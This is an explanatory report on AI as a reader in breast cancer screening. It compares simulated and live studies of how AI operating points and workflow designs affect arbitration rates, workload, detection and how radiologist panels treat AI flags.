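How often an AI reader disagrees with radiologists depends heavily on where a programme sets the operating point and when it uses the AI's reading. *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms* (Larsen, Aglen and colleagues, 2022) simulates 11 workflows using 122,969 past mammograms from central Norway, all scored by one AI system. When two radiologists had read each mammogram, 8.8% went to consensus. In the simulated workflows that combined the AI with radiologists, the share ranged from 2.3% to 14.2%, with the same software and images.

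The highest consensus figure came from replacing one radiologist with the AI and having it flag the roughly 10% of mammograms with the top scores. The lowest came from having two radiologists read only that top 10% and nobody read the rest, so few cases could go to consensus. This would have cut reading by 90% but found only 653 of the 752 cancers that ordinary double reading found.

These consensus rates include cases that both readers flagged, but for one workflow we can calculate the disagreement rate. Larsen and colleagues set the AI to flag 5.8% of women, the same share as the average radiologist. Together, the AI and a radiologist flagged 10.4%, so both flagged about 1.2% and they disagreed on 9.2%. Two radiologists with the same average flag rate disagreed on only 6.0%. Setting the AI to flag as many women as a radiologist therefore doesn't keep disagreement at the level between two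 radiologists, because the AI tends to flag different women.

Small changes in the operating point can also change the arbitration rate considerably. In *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, Elhakim, Stougaard and colleagues (2023) simulated replacing the first reader with AI for 257,671 mammograms from southern Denmark. The AI scored each one from 0 to 10. An operating point of 9.71 gave it the same specificity as the first readers, and one of 9.57 gave it the same sensitivity. Lowering the operating point from 9.71 to 9.57 raised the share of women the AI flagged from 2.7% to 4.0%, and the arbitration rate from 4.0% to 5.1%. With two radiologists, the arbitration rate had been 2.9%.

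In the simulation, the lower operating point found 33 more cancers, with roughly 85 more arbitrations and 50 more recalls for each additional cancer. As with the flagging rule, whether to choose it depends on how much weight one gives to finding a cancer compared with the extra arbitrations and recalls.

### Replacing one reader

The largest increase in arbitration, from 3.3% to 12.3%, comes from *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* (Sharma, Ng and colleagues, 2023), which simulated replacing the second reader with AI for 275,900 mammograms from the UK and Hungary. The developers had chosen an operating point that balanced the AI's own sensitivity and specificity, the approach Sorkin and Woods warned about for alarms that work alongside a person. At the British sites, the AI wrongly flagged about 10% of healthy women, compared with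 2–4% in the Danish simulation.

Human workload fell by an estimated 30.0–44.8%, even though arbitration nearly quadrupled. The lower estimate assumes that an arbitration takes four times as long as an ordinary reading. If a programme counts only hours, removing one reading for every woman saves more time than many extra disagreements add.

The simulation is much less informative about what those disagreements would reveal. When the AI flagged a woman whom both radiologists had cleared, no arbitrator had reviewed her case, so Sharma and colleagues used the second radiologist's original decision, which was always "no recall". The AI flagged 111 of the 373 interval cancers, but the simulation counted only 27 of those 111 as detected.

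Elhakim and colleagues instead simulated an arbitrator as accurate as the real ones had been. This arbitrator can uphold the AI's flags, but the assumed accuracy is probably too high. The real arbitrators' accuracy was measured on cases in which at least one radiologist had seen something suspicious, and a cancer that two radiologists missed is likely to be harder to recognise.

The net result also combines newly found cancers with newly missed ones. At the higher operating point, the Danish simulation found 13 more cancers than two radiologists did, because it found 79 that had surfaced as interval cancers but missed 66 that the radiologists had caught at screening.

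It also matters which reader the AI replaces. *AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms* (Elhakim, Stougaard and colleagues, 2024) used 249,402 mammograms from the same region and a different AI, an earlier version of the Lunit product that New South Wales chose. Replacing the first reader raised the arbitration rate by 0.99 percentage points, with no clear change in accuracy. Replacing the second reader, at the same operating point, raised it by 1.22 points and lowered sensitivity by 1.58 points. Second readers in this region were usually the more senior radiologists, and they were more accurate. A programme that replaces the second reader because the AI is meant to be a check may therefore lose its more accurate reader.

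### Five English services

In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested a Google system as an AI second reader on past mammograms from 115,973 women at five English screening services, then ran it live at 12 sites.

The researchers followed the women in the first part for up to 39 months and counted 2,001 cancers. The AI flagged 54.1% of these and the first human reader flagged 43.7%. Both figures are low because the count includes cancers found at the next screen. The AI also recalled more women, 6.5% against 5.5%, because the researchers had chosen operating points that favoured sensitivity.

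The direction of disagreement probably depends on whether a woman has attended before. At first screens, the AI recalled 7.1% of women and the first reader 11.8%. At later screens, the overall figures imply recall rates of about 6.4% for the AI and 4.5% for the first reader. The AI analysed only the four current images, so at later screens it lacked the earlier mammograms that help radiologists. We would therefore expect this AI mainly to oppose recalls at first screens and to add them at later ones. This supports New South Wales's decision to start with first screens, although the state uses different software.

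Kelly and colleagues then simulated replacing the second reader:

| | Two humans | Human and AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening reads by humans | 249,916 | 133,943 | −46.4% |
| Arbitration reads | 7,740 | 12,408 | +60.3% |
| Total, counting an arbitration as five reads | 288,616 | 195,983 | −32.1% |

(Screening reads fall by less than half because about 9,000 women had mammograms that the AI could not process, and they kept two human readers.)

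The AI saved 115,973 screening reads and added 4,668 arbitration reads, or about one for every 25 saved. That is a much wider gap than the two percentages suggest. The saving would disappear only if an arbitration took as long as about 25 ordinary readings. However, the saved and added hours may belong to different people. Some services let radiographers read mammograms but not arbitrate, so replacing a reader could free radiographers while giving scarce radiologists more to do.

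A human paired with the AI flagged 231 cancers that two humans had missed, but missed 40 that the two humans had caught. This raised detection by 17.7% or 20.2%, depending on the service's arbitration rules. These figures count cancers that would have reached an arbitrator or a clinic, but no arbitrator judged the AI's flags. The AI marked the correct breast in 88.0% of the interval cancers it flagged, but the exact tumour in only 58.1%. If the AI marks the wrong spot, an arbitrator could easily dismiss a correct flag.

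Kelly and colleagues classed 93% of the 231 extra cancers as high risk. This only partly addresses the worry about overdiagnosis, because they counted every invasive cancer as high risk, even small ones of the lowest grade.

### The live test and its limits

The second part ran at 12 sites across two London services between November 2023 and February 2024. The AI read mammograms from 9,266 women as they came in, but its results did not affect anyone's care. This approach, often called silent running, lets a programme measure disagreements before it has to act on them.

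The researchers set the first operating points using old data, and planned to check recall rates after about two weeks. They aimed to keep the AI within two limits:

- its recall rate should be no more than two percentage points above the first reader's
- the predicted arbitration rate should stay below 2.5 times the rate with two human readers.

The AI far exceeded the first limit at both services, so the researchers raised the operating points:

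| | AI recalled | First reader recalled | Gap (points) | Possible disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service 1, at first | 11.3% | 3.8% | 7.5 | 7.5–15.1% |
| Service 1, adjusted | 6.7% | 4.7% | 2.0 | 2.0–11.4% |
| Service 2, at first | 12.3% | 5.3% | 7.0 | 7.0–17.6% |
| Service 2, adjusted | 10% | 4.7% | 5.3 | 5.3–14.7% |

(The last column gives the lowest and highest rates that the two recall rates allow.)

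After the adjustment, service 1 was exactly at the limit and service 2 was still well over it.

The second limit is stricter in some places than in others. In the older data, service 1 arbitrated 3.9% of cases, so a limit of 2.5 times that rate would be about 10%. Service 2 arbitrated every recall, even when both readers agreed, and its rate was 12.1%, so the same multiple would allow 30%. A limit on extra arbitrations per 1,000 women would be easier to compare with the staff available.

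Neither limit measures whether the AI's flags are accurate. The researchers used recall rates because outcomes were not yet available, and the live test found only 73 cancers. A limit on recalls can at least stop an AI from overwhelming the arbitrators.

### Why the AI began to flag too many women

An operating point is a fixed number, so if scores rise overall, more women score above it even when no more of them have cancer. Such a change between the data used to set up a system and the data it later receives is called distribution shift, or drift. The researchers had tuned the operating points on mammograms from around 2016 and used those same points in late 2023.

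The AI could still tell cancers from healthy breasts about as well as before. In both the old and the new data, it had about a 98% chance of scoring a randomly chosen breast with a cancer found by screening higher than a randomly chosen breast without one. The problem was mainly where the cut-off fell, which is why moving it helped.

Kelly and colleagues suggest several causes. One is new equipment. In the older data, the AI recalled 6.3% of women imaged on one Hologic machine and 10.9% of those imaged on its newer replacement. Another is that the human readers had become more specific, particularly at service 2, which would widen the gap even if the AI's scores had stayed the same. A third is that the mix of women differed, with more cancers in the period after the adjustment.

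A sudden rise in disagreement could therefore come from a new X-ray machine, a change in the human readers or a change in who attends. It does not by itself show that the AI has become worse or started finding more cancers. Recall rates also varied a lot from week to week, which makes it hard to distinguish real drift from chance. The researchers expect that new operating points can correct moderate drift, but larger changes in the images may require retraining. Their eight weeks of data were too few to show how often a programme would need either.

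### Counting the AI only when it agrees

Screening programs can avoid most of the extra arbitration by using the AI as the second reader only when it agrees with the first. If they disagree, a second human reads the mammogram, and the case goes to arbitration only if the two humans differ. This is practical because the AI is fast. In the London test, it typically finished within 18 minutes of the screen, while the first human reader took about two days to finish.

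*Artificial intelligence as supporting reader in breast screening*, a 2023 study that simulated this design on 280,594 cases, found that it would remove 87% of second human readings. In the simulation, 2% of cases went to arbitration, compared with 13% when the AI's disagreements went straight to the arbitrator. Screening performance was no worse than with two human readers, within the margin the researchers allowed.

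The AI and the first reader disagreed just as often in this design. All 35,199 of their disagreements went to a second human reader, who disagreed with the first in only 5,056 cases. In the other 30,143, the second reader agreed with the first, and the AI's opinion no longer counted.

The agree-only design loses most of the AI's ability to find cancers that people miss. If the first reader passes a woman and the AI flags her, she is recalled only if a second human also sees the problem. In Sharma and colleagues' similar data, the AI flagged 30% of interval cancers, most of which two radiologists had passed. The agree-only design would send those women home again, unless the second reader looked more carefully because the case was in dispute.

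It can also miss cancers that double reading now finds. When the first reader and the AI both clear a woman, nobody else looks, so a tumour that only the second human would have noticed goes undetected. The design suits a programme that mainly wants to save work and is not trying to raise its detection rate.

The simulation can't show how the second reader would behave. It used decisions that radiologists had made while reading every woman's mammogram, and the great majority of those women were healthy. Under the new design, radiologists would see only the cases on which a colleague and the AI had disagreed, and they would know this. That might make them more alert, but it might also lead them to recall more women or give too much weight to the AI.

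### Adding the AI as a third reader

A programme that wants to find more cancers can keep both radiologists and add the AI. Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, tested this in live screening at a German unit with six sites. Two radiologists read mammograms from 15,356 women without seeing the AI's results. A case went to a consensus meeting if either radiologist found it suspicious or the AI gave it the top score of 10.

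| | Two radiologists | With AI as third reader | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases at consensus | 1,403 (9.1%) | 2,264 (14.7%) | +861 |
| Women recalled | 689 | 838 | +149 |
| Cancers found | 105 (0.68%) | 115 (0.75%) | +10 |

The meetings therefore considered about 86 extra cases for every extra cancer, and recalled 15 extra women. Disagreements between human readers in Norway had a higher yield, at one cancer per 51 disagreements. But the comparison puts the AI at a disadvantage, because its ten extra cancers were by definition ones that both radiologists had already cleared.

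All nine invasive cancers that only the AI found were "Luminal-A-like", a type that responds to hormones and usually grows slowly. The AI missed 13 cancers, four of which were "triple-negative", an often aggressive type that lacks the three receptors targeted by common breast cancer drugs. It found the other eight triple-negative cancers, while the average radiologist found about ten of the 12. These numbers are too small to show a general weakness in the AI, but the results are a reason to keep human readers and to avoid treating all ten extra detections as equally valuable.

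Lehnen and colleagues also estimated what would have happened if the AI had replaced one radiologist. The remaining radiologist and the AI would have found about 110 cancers, with 1,848 cases sent to consensus and 704 recalls. We estimate from their averages that the AI and a radiologist would have disagreed on about 10% of women, while two radiologists disagreed on about 7%. Keeping the second radiologist found about five more cancers, but required about 15,000 extra readings and 416 more consensus cases.

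The unit used the software's standard cut-off, but the results suggest that a different one would have been better. Among the top-scoring cases that the AI flagged only for calcium specks, none with a suspicious area scoring below 75 out of 100 turned out to be cancer. Several of the missed cancers were dense spots that scored 9, just below the cut-off. If the AI had flagged dense spots that scored 9 but not the calcium-speck cases below 75, its sensitivity would have risen from 88.7% to 93.0%, and its flags from 1,223 to 1,759. The researchers chose these rules after seeing the results, so the rules may work less well elsewhere.

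### Warning only about strongly suspicious cases

PRAIM's safety net, which warns a radiologist who has just passed a highly suspicious mammogram, intervened much less often. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, report what happened to 260,739 women in Germany for whom at least one of the two radiologists used the software:

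| Stage | Women | Share of women screened |
|---|---|---|
| AI found the mammogram highly suspicious | 3,959 | 1.5% |
| Radiologist had passed it and saw a warning | 2,233 | 0.9% |
| Radiologist accepted the warning | 1,077 | 0.4% |
| Consensus meeting recalled the woman | 541 | 0.2% |
| Clinic found cancer | 204 | 0.08% |

About one warning in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis, and 38% of the women recalled after an accepted warning had cancer. PRAIM's strict operating point probably explains much of this high yield. The AI in Lehnen and colleagues' study flagged 8.0% of women, five times the share flagged by PRAIM's AI.

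The developers had used separate German data to set PRAIM's cut-off in advance so that it would select 1.5% of women, and it did. In the London test, by contrast, old operating points selected far too many. A programme can therefore plan the number of flags if the cut-off is tuned on data from women similar to those it screens.

Eisemann and colleagues write that radiologists would otherwise have missed the 204 cancers. That is probably an overestimate, because another radiologist also read each mammogram and might have flagged some of these cancers. They don't yet know how many of the 1,156 warnings that radiologists rejected were for actual cancers, but they plan to find out from two to three years of follow-up.

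In PRAIM, disagreements in the other direction were much less useful. The AI tagged 59.4% of the women's mammograms as normal, but radiologists sent 8,032 of these to consensus anyway. Consensus meetings led to 1,905 recalls, and 20 of the recalled women had cancer. About one in 400 of these disagreements found a cancer, compared with one in 11 warnings.

Overall, the researchers estimate that the software raised detection from 5.7 to 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women and slightly reduced recalls, from 38.3 to 37.4 per 1,000. About 60% of the extra cancers were DCIS, so overdiagnosis is a concern here too.

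These estimates depend on a large statistical correction. Radiologists chose when to use the software, and some used it for mammograms tagged as normal but switched to another viewer for the rest. This moved cancers into the comparison group, so the researchers had to change their planned analysis. Before the correction, the cancer detection rate was 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 6.0 without. The researchers' checks support the corrected figure, but a randomised trial would have avoided the problem.

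### Letting the AI read alone when it is confident

The AI can also decide some cases by itself and leave the others to two radiologists. *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (Radiological Society of North America, 2025) describes a Dutch simulation of this approach by Verboom and colleagues. Their AI estimated each mammogram's probability of cancer and the uncertainty of that estimate. When the uncertainty was low, the AI's decision was final; otherwise, two radiologists read the mammogram as usual.

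The researchers used half of 41,469 mammograms from Utrecht to choose the cut-offs and the other half to test them. The AI was certain about 38% of cases. The recall rate was 23.6 per 1,000 women, compared with 23.9 with two radiologists, and the cancer detection rate was 6.6 per 1,000, compared with 6.7. The AI was more accurate when it was certain, which is essential for this design. It was more often uncertain about younger women with dense breasts, so these women would still usually have two human readers.

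The AI dismissed only one cancer that screening had found, a DCIS in a 52-year-old woman. The two radiologists had disagreed about her, and arbitration led to her recall. Under the new strategy, no radiologist would have had the chance to disagree with the AI's dismissal. The AI would also have made 19% of the recall decisions without a radiologist, although Verboom notes that most women want at least one radiologist to read their mammogram.

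In the third scenario of Elhakim and colleagues' 2024 Danish study, the AI similarly cleared the lowest-risk women, recalled the highest-risk ones and left the middle half to two radiologists. Arbitration fell by 0.88 points, sensitivity rose by 1.33 points and human reading fell by 49.7%. This was the best of the three results, but the researchers chose and tested the cut-offs on the same mammograms, which can make an AI look better than it is. According to RSNA's *Easing Workload Pressures While Maintaining Cancer Detection Accuracy*, Danish guidelines don't allow AI to replace both readers, so Elhakim considers replacing the first reader more feasible.

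Another part of Denmark, the Capital Region, has used a more cautious version in practice. RSNA's *AI Screening Assistance Could Safely Alleviate a Third of Radiologists’ Mammography Workload* reports that AI selected about 70% of women for a single human reading and helped radiologists assess the higher-risk women, whose mammograms still had two human readings. Reading work fell by 33.5%, the cancer detection rate rose from 0.70% to 0.82%, and the false-positive rate fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. These figures come from different women before and after the change, so the AI may not have caused all of the improvement.

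AI may soon read mammograms alone in practice, not only in simulations. Vara, which makes the software used in PRAIM, announced in September 2026 that it had received European certification for autonomous AI in breast screening, according to *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026).

Disagreement rates in these designs are low partly because there are fewer opinions to compare. Having fewer opinions also makes drift harder to notice. Because a human had read the same mammograms, the London researchers could see that the AI was flagging too many women. A programme that lets AI read alone would need radiologists to check a random sample of the mammograms it read, including those it cleared.

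### Comparing the designs

The rates in this table count different things, so a lower figure doesn't necessarily mean the AI agrees more with radiologists. Extra cancers are the number per 1,000 women beyond what two human readers found, unless otherwise noted.

| Design | Source | Evidence | Disagreement or arbitration | Extra cancers | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI replaces second reader | Sharma and colleagues | Simulated | Arbitration 3.3% → 12.3% | AI-only flags automatically dismissed | Human work −30.0% to −44.8% |
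| AI replaces second reader | Kelly and colleagues | Simulated | Arbitration reads +60.3% | 1.5–1.7, before arbitration | Reading time −32.1% |
| AI replaces second reader | Kelly and colleagues | Live, silent | AI recalls 2.0 and 5.3 points above first reader's, after adjustment | No effect on care | No effect on care |
| AI replaces first reader | Elhakim and colleagues, 2023 | Simulated | Arbitration 2.9% → 4.0% or 5.1% | 0.05 or 0.18 | One human reading removed |
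| AI counts only when it agrees | *Artificial intelligence as supporting reader in breast screening* | Simulated | 13% to a second human, 2% to arbitration | Little scope for any | Second readings −87% |
| AI is a third reader | Lehnen and colleagues | Live | Consensus 9.1% → 14.7% | 0.7 | No readings saved, 861 more consensus cases |
| AI warns about strongly suspicious cases | Eisemann and colleagues | Live | Warnings shown for 0.9% | Up to 0.8 from warnings | No readings removed |
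| AI reads alone when certain | RSNA, Utrecht | Simulated | None possible in 38% of cases | −0.1 | Human reading −38% |
| AI decides low- and high-risk cases | Elhakim and colleagues, 2024 | Simulated | Arbitration −0.88 points | 0.1 | Human reading −49.7% |
| One human reads low-risk cases | RSNA, Capital Region | Live | None between humans in about 70% of cases | 1.2, before and after | Human reading −33.5% |

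## Who decides when the human and the AI differ

An AI second reader can find extra cancers only if someone upholds its flags, so a programme's results depend on both its software and how it settles disagreements.

### Ways to settle a disagreement

Recalling every woman whom either reader flags ensures that no cancer a reader noticed is dismissed, but it also turns every false flag into a clinic visit. The Dutch region without arbitration could work this way because its radiologists flagged so few women. Adding an AI makes the rule much less practical. In the German study by Lehnen and colleagues, recalling everyone whom a radiologist or the AI had flagged would have raised the recall rate from 5.5% to 14.7%.

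Most European programmes ask a third reader or a panel to decide when two readers disagree, as did the two Italian programmes studied in *On the role of arbitration of discordant double readings of screening mammography* (Caumo, Brunelli and colleagues, 2011). In Coventry, a third reader reviewed 5,635 disagreements in two screening rounds (Garnett, 2011, *Arbitration cancers*). The unit recalled 1,519 of the women (27%) and found 128 cancers, or one for every 44 disagreements. Norway's consensus meetings recalled about a quarter of their disagreements and found one cancer for every 51. But neither yield includes cancers in women the arbitrators chose not to recall, so the similarity doesn't show that the two methods are equally good.

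*Independent Double Reading of Screening Mammograms in the Netherlands* (Duijm, Groenewoud and colleagues, 2004) followed women who were not recalled after two radiologists disagreed about their mammograms. The radiologists disagreed about 332 of 65,779 women and settled 149 of those cases by discussion. A panel of three radiologists decided the other 183, recalling a woman if any member voted to. The panel recalled 89 women, of whom 20 had cancer. Of the 94 it did not recall, three had cancer at the disputed spot when they came back two years later. Compared with recalling all 183, the panel spared about 30 women a clinic visit for each diagnosis it delayed.

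A single arbitrator may miss more cancers. In the later Dutch exercise with a third radiologist, arbitration of blinded readings would have reduced recalls by about 12 per 1,000 women and cancers detected by about 0.7 per 1,000, or one cancer missed for every 17 recalls avoided. Klompenhouwer and colleagues found a better compromise in arbitrating only the low-suspicion disagreements and recalling the rest directly, which lowered the recall rate without lowering detection or sensitivity. A programme could similarly recall the women with the highest AI scores without arbitration, but it would first need to know how often such flags are right when a human has judged the mammogram normal.

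The quickest option is to let the human reader decide, because they already have the images open. PRAIM's safety net does this at the first step, and radiologists in the study by Eisemann and colleagues rejected about half of its warnings. But to accept a warning, readers must overrule a decision they made moments earlier, and no colleague checks whether they were right to reject one.

Programmes may also need to reconsider whom they choose as arbitrators. Public Health England's *Guidance on who can undertake arbitration* (2016) recommends readers with more than two years' experience who also work in assessment clinics, and stresses decision-making "with good specificity". This emphasis makes sense when two humans disagree, because arbitration can then only remove recalls. When the AI flags a woman whom two humans would have passed, the arbitrator may catch a cancer that the programme would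 otherwise have missed. Someone selected and audited for keeping recalls low may be too quick to dismiss these flags.

### Cancers that arbitration loses

Human arbitration misses some cancers even without AI. In Norway, Martiniussen and colleagues found that women dismissed at consensus had 2.4 times the odds of an interval cancer as women whom both radiologists had passed (3.9 versus 1.7 per 1,000). They also cite a British study that found a similar gap, with 6.1–7.7 per 1,000 after a dismissal and 2.9 after a negative screen.

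The Norwegian meetings dismissed 27,008 disagreements, and 340 of the women involved (1.3%) were diagnosed with breast cancer within two years. Doctors found 97 of these cancers between screens and 243 at the next screen. If all 340 tumours had been visible at the time of the meetings, the meetings would have caught about two-thirds of the cancers brought to them (697 of 1,037).

The real share must be higher, since some of the tumours had not yet formed and others were in a different place from the one the radiologists discussed. Some women are also at higher risk. Women whom the Norwegian meetings recalled, and whom a clinic cleared after a full set of tests, still had 1.8 times the odds of an interval cancer, so the dismissals probably explain only part of the 2.4. But clinics also make mistakes. In an earlier Norwegian review, 42.9% of the interval cancers that followed a false alarm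 came from the same finding that had led to the recall.

The interval cancers that followed a panel's dismissal were no milder than those in women whom both radiologists had cleared. Their median diameter was 20 mm, against 19 mm, and 42.1% had spread to the lymph nodes, against 39.9%. So although the cancers that panels catch tend to be small and slow-growing, the ones they dismiss are not necessarily harmless.

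Martiniussen and colleagues suggest giving dismissed women another mammogram after one year instead of two. This would add a third verdict between "recall" and "normal", which seems well suited to an AI flag that an arbitrator can neither confirm nor explain away. In their study, it would have led to about 27,000 more mammograms and some more false alarms.

### How Swedish panels treated AI flags

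The best comparison of human and AI flags comes from ScreenTrustCAD, a trial at a single Swedish centre that ran from April 2021 to June 2022. Two radiologists and an AI made by Lunit independently read mammograms from 54,991 women. If any of the three flagged a woman, two radiologists discussed her case and decided whether to recall her. Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer* gives the counts:

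| Who flagged the mammogram | Flags | Recalled | Cancers found | Cancer among those recalled | Cancers per 100 flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 | 22% | 1.0 |
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 | 3.4% | 0.5 |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | about 61 | 25% | 9.7 |
| Both radiologists, not the AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | about 9 | 2.5% | 1.4 |

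When all three flagged a woman, the panels recalled her 82.6% of the time.

In the first two rows, one reader flagged the woman and the other two did not. The panels were three times as likely to recall her if that reader was a radiologist rather than the AI, yet the recalled women whom only the AI had flagged were over six times as likely to have cancer as those whom only a radiologist had flagged. The next two rows show the same pattern when two readers flagged the woman and one did not.

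The AI's advantage per flag is much smaller. The panels found cancer in 1.0% of the women whom only the AI had flagged and 0.5% of those whom only one radiologist had flagged. Those rates rest on 19 and nine cancers, so chance could explain the gap. The gap is smaller still for invasive cancers alone, at about 0.6% and 0.4%. In the last two rows, flags that a radiologist and the AI shared led to a cancer diagnosis about seven times as often as flags that only the two radiologists shared, a difference far too large to be chance.

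The researchers, led by Karin Dembrower, suspect that radiologists relied on a colleague's flag more than on the AI's. If so, the panels may have recalled women flagged by the AI only if their mammograms looked alarming, but women flagged by a colleague even if their mammograms looked only slightly odd. That would explain why the panels recalled few of the women flagged by the AI and found cancer in many of those they did recall.

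But panels that applied the same threshold to the AI's and the radiologists' flags could also have produced these figures. They might have recalled every woman whose chance of cancer was above 2%, whoever had flagged her. Of the women the AI flagged, 20 might have had an 85% chance of cancer, 66 a 3% chance, and the rest a chance below the threshold. The panels would then have recalled 86 of them and found 19 cancers, a yield of 22%. Of the women the radiologists flagged, 263 might each have had a 3.4% chance, which gives nine cancers and a yield of 3.4%. Both yields match the trial's, but the panels would not have dismissed any AI flag above the threshold.

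The yield among recalled women is an average, so it doesn't show the panel's threshold, which is the level of suspicion at which it would only just recall a woman. The AI may have flagged a mix of obvious oversights and obvious false alarms. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that the researchers also acknowledge that the AI may respond to signs radiologists find hard to see. In that case, the panels could have missed cancers without being prejudiced against the AI.

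If the panels had recalled AI-only flags as readily as single-radiologist flags, they would have recalled about 180 more women. It is possible that none of them had cancer. If 3.4% did, as with the radiologists' flags, the panels would have found six more cancers.

Following up the dismissed women would help to settle this, and the researchers planned to count interval cancers after enough time had passed. They could compare the 1,800 women dismissed after only the AI flagged them with the 1,595 dismissed after only one radiologist did. A higher rate of later cancers in the AI group would not alone show that the panels had dismissed visible tumours, because an AI may pick out women at high risk who have no visible tumour yet. The cancers would also have to appear where the AI had marked the image, and reviewers who didn't know the outcome would have to see something suspicious there in the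 original. The 388 women dismissed after both a radiologist and the AI flagged them deserve the closest look, because cancer was so common among similar women whom the panels recalled.

Even that would not show that the panel dismissed a flag because it was labelled as the AI's. To test this, a programme could hide the source of a random half of its flags from the panel and compare the decisions on the two halves.

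### An AI as the arbitrator

The Swedish figures also give a rough idea of how an AI would do as an arbitrator between two humans. The radiologists disagreed with each other about 2,490 women, the sum of the second and third rows of the table. We can work out what would have happened to these women under different rules:

| Rule for the 2,490 disagreements | Cases for the panel | Women recalled | Cancers found |
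|---|---|---|---|
| Recall everyone | 0 | 2,490 | at least 70 |
| Panel decides (what happened) | 2,490 | 507 | 70 |
| AI decides | 0 | 632 | at least 61 |
| AI dismisses the women it did not flag, panel decides the rest | 632 | 244 | 61 |

("At least" allows for cancers among women whom the panels dismissed.)

If the AI had made the decision alone, the programme would have recalled 125 more women than the panels did. It would also have found fewer cancers, unless there were at least nine among the women the panels decided not to recall. The AI looks better as a filter that chooses which cases the panel discusses. It would have removed three-quarters of the discussions and about half of the recalls, but missed nine cancers, or one for every 29 recalls avoided. That is close to the trade-off the Dutch panel made.

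These calculations assume that the panels would have decided the remaining cases the same way, which is doubtful because the panels knew what the AI had flagged. The rule also works only when both readers are human. If the AI is one of the two readers and also arbitrates, its reading always stands. A programme could use a second AI to arbitrate, but the two systems might make the same errors.

### What senior readers did with 1,345 flags

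A Scottish study called GEMINI recorded how long arbitrators spent on the AI's flags and why they dismissed them. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports on 10,889 women screened in Grampian between February and October 2023. Two humans read each mammogram and a third settled disagreements, all without seeing the AI's result. If the human readers decided against recall but the AI had flagged the woman, two or three senior readers reviewed her mammogram with the AI's suspicious regions outlined.

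This happened to 1,345 women, or 12.4%. The senior readers recalled 55 of them and found 11 cancers, on top of the 106 from routine reading. Seven were invasive and of middle or high grade, and three of the other four were high-grade DCIS. These tumours are more worrying than the slow-growing ones that only the AI found in Germany, though both groups are tiny. Four of the 11 women had already been through ordinary arbitration and had not been recalled.

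A member of the study team timed the reviews with a stopwatch:

| Length of review | Flags | Recalled | Cancers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 seconds | 848 | 7 (0.8%) | 3 |
| 30–60 seconds | 357 | 19 (5.3%) | 4 |
| 1–2 minutes | 114 | 19 (16.7%) | 2 |
| 2–5 minutes | 16 | 5 (31.3%) | 2 |
| Not recorded | 10 | 5 (50.0%) | 0 |

About 90% of the reviews took no longer than an ordinary reading, which averages 59 seconds. Even if every timed review had lasted the maximum for its time category, the panel would have spent only about 18 hours in total. Longer reviews ended in recall more often, but people naturally spend longer on doubtful cases, so this doesn't show that the readers should have slowed down. The readers recognised three of the cancers in less than half a minute, so at least some of the missed tumours were easy to see once the right place was pointed out.

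The readers gave these reasons for the 1,290 dismissals:

| Reason | Share of dismissals |
|---|---|
| No notable change from earlier mammograms | 53.6% |
| The marked area looked benign | 30.2% |
| Calcium in a blood vessel | 7.0% |
| Scar or change from earlier surgery | 2.6% |
| Nothing visible | 2.4% |
| An earlier assessment had found no cancer there | 1.6% |

The readers could nearly always see something where the AI had marked the image, but they disagreed with the AI about what it meant. More than half of the time they relied on earlier images, which this AI does not use. De Vries and colleagues suggest that giving the software those images could reduce the work further. It would also make the remaining flags harder to dismiss. If an area looks the same as it did in earlier images, that is good evidence against cancer but not proof, because some tumours grow slowly.

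If the Swedish AI also flagged many old, unchanged findings, that would largely explain why the panels were reluctant to recall women based on its flags. A panel can be right to dismiss most of an AI's flags and still recall women for the ones that matter.

We can compare how strict different arbitrators were across the other live studies. In Hungary, a single radiologist reviewed the AI-flagged cases that two other radiologists had not recalled (*Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection*, Ng, Oberije and colleagues, 2023).

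| Source | Who reviewed the AI's flags | Flags | Recalled | Cancer among those recalled | Cancers per 100 flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic Imaging (ScreenTrustCAD) | Two radiologists | 1,886 | 4.6% | 22% | 1.0 |
| De Vries and colleagues (GEMINI) | Two or three senior readers | 1,345 | 4.1% | 20% | 0.8 |
| Ng and colleagues | One radiologist | about 2,200 | 3% | 34% | 1.1 |
| Lehnen and colleagues | Two readers and a programme director | 861 | 17.3% | 6.7% | 1.2 |

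The German meetings recalled about four times as large a share of the AI's flags as the Swedish and Scottish panels did, but found about the same number of cancers per flag. This is only mild evidence that the stricter panels were not dismissing many cancers. The AIs, the operating points and the women all differed between studies. Two of the studies also had only ten or 11 cancers, so even a twofold difference could go unnoticed. The GEMINI panel's low recall rate is also surprising, because the panel was told to recall women with subtle signs as well as clearly suspicious ones.

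It will take three years of follow-up to learn how many cancers the GEMINI panel missed. At a stricter operating point, the AI would have raised 896 flags instead of 1,345, and these would have included ten of the 11 cancers. The 449 flags it would have dropped were the least useful, leading to ten recalls and one cancer diagnosis.

De Vries and colleagues also simulated 17 ways of using the AI, most of which let it replace some second readings to save work. In their main design, the AI served as the second reader only when it and the first reader both decided not to recall the woman, and the senior readers still reviewed the AI's extra flags. This design still found all 11 additional cancers and left the recall rate almost unchanged. It reduced the number of human readings by 31% with one person reviewing each flag, 25% with two and 19% with three. Three similar designs with stricter operating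 points found only nine or ten extra cancers, but reduced recalls by 2.9–5.6% and human readings by 33–36%.

The results don't cover the roughly one in ten women whose images the AI couldn't process. The AI also flagged 14.6% of women, up from 13.0% in an earlier test at the same site. Its manufacturer had recommended recalibrating it, but the researchers didn't have time.

### When a simulation has to invent the arbitrator

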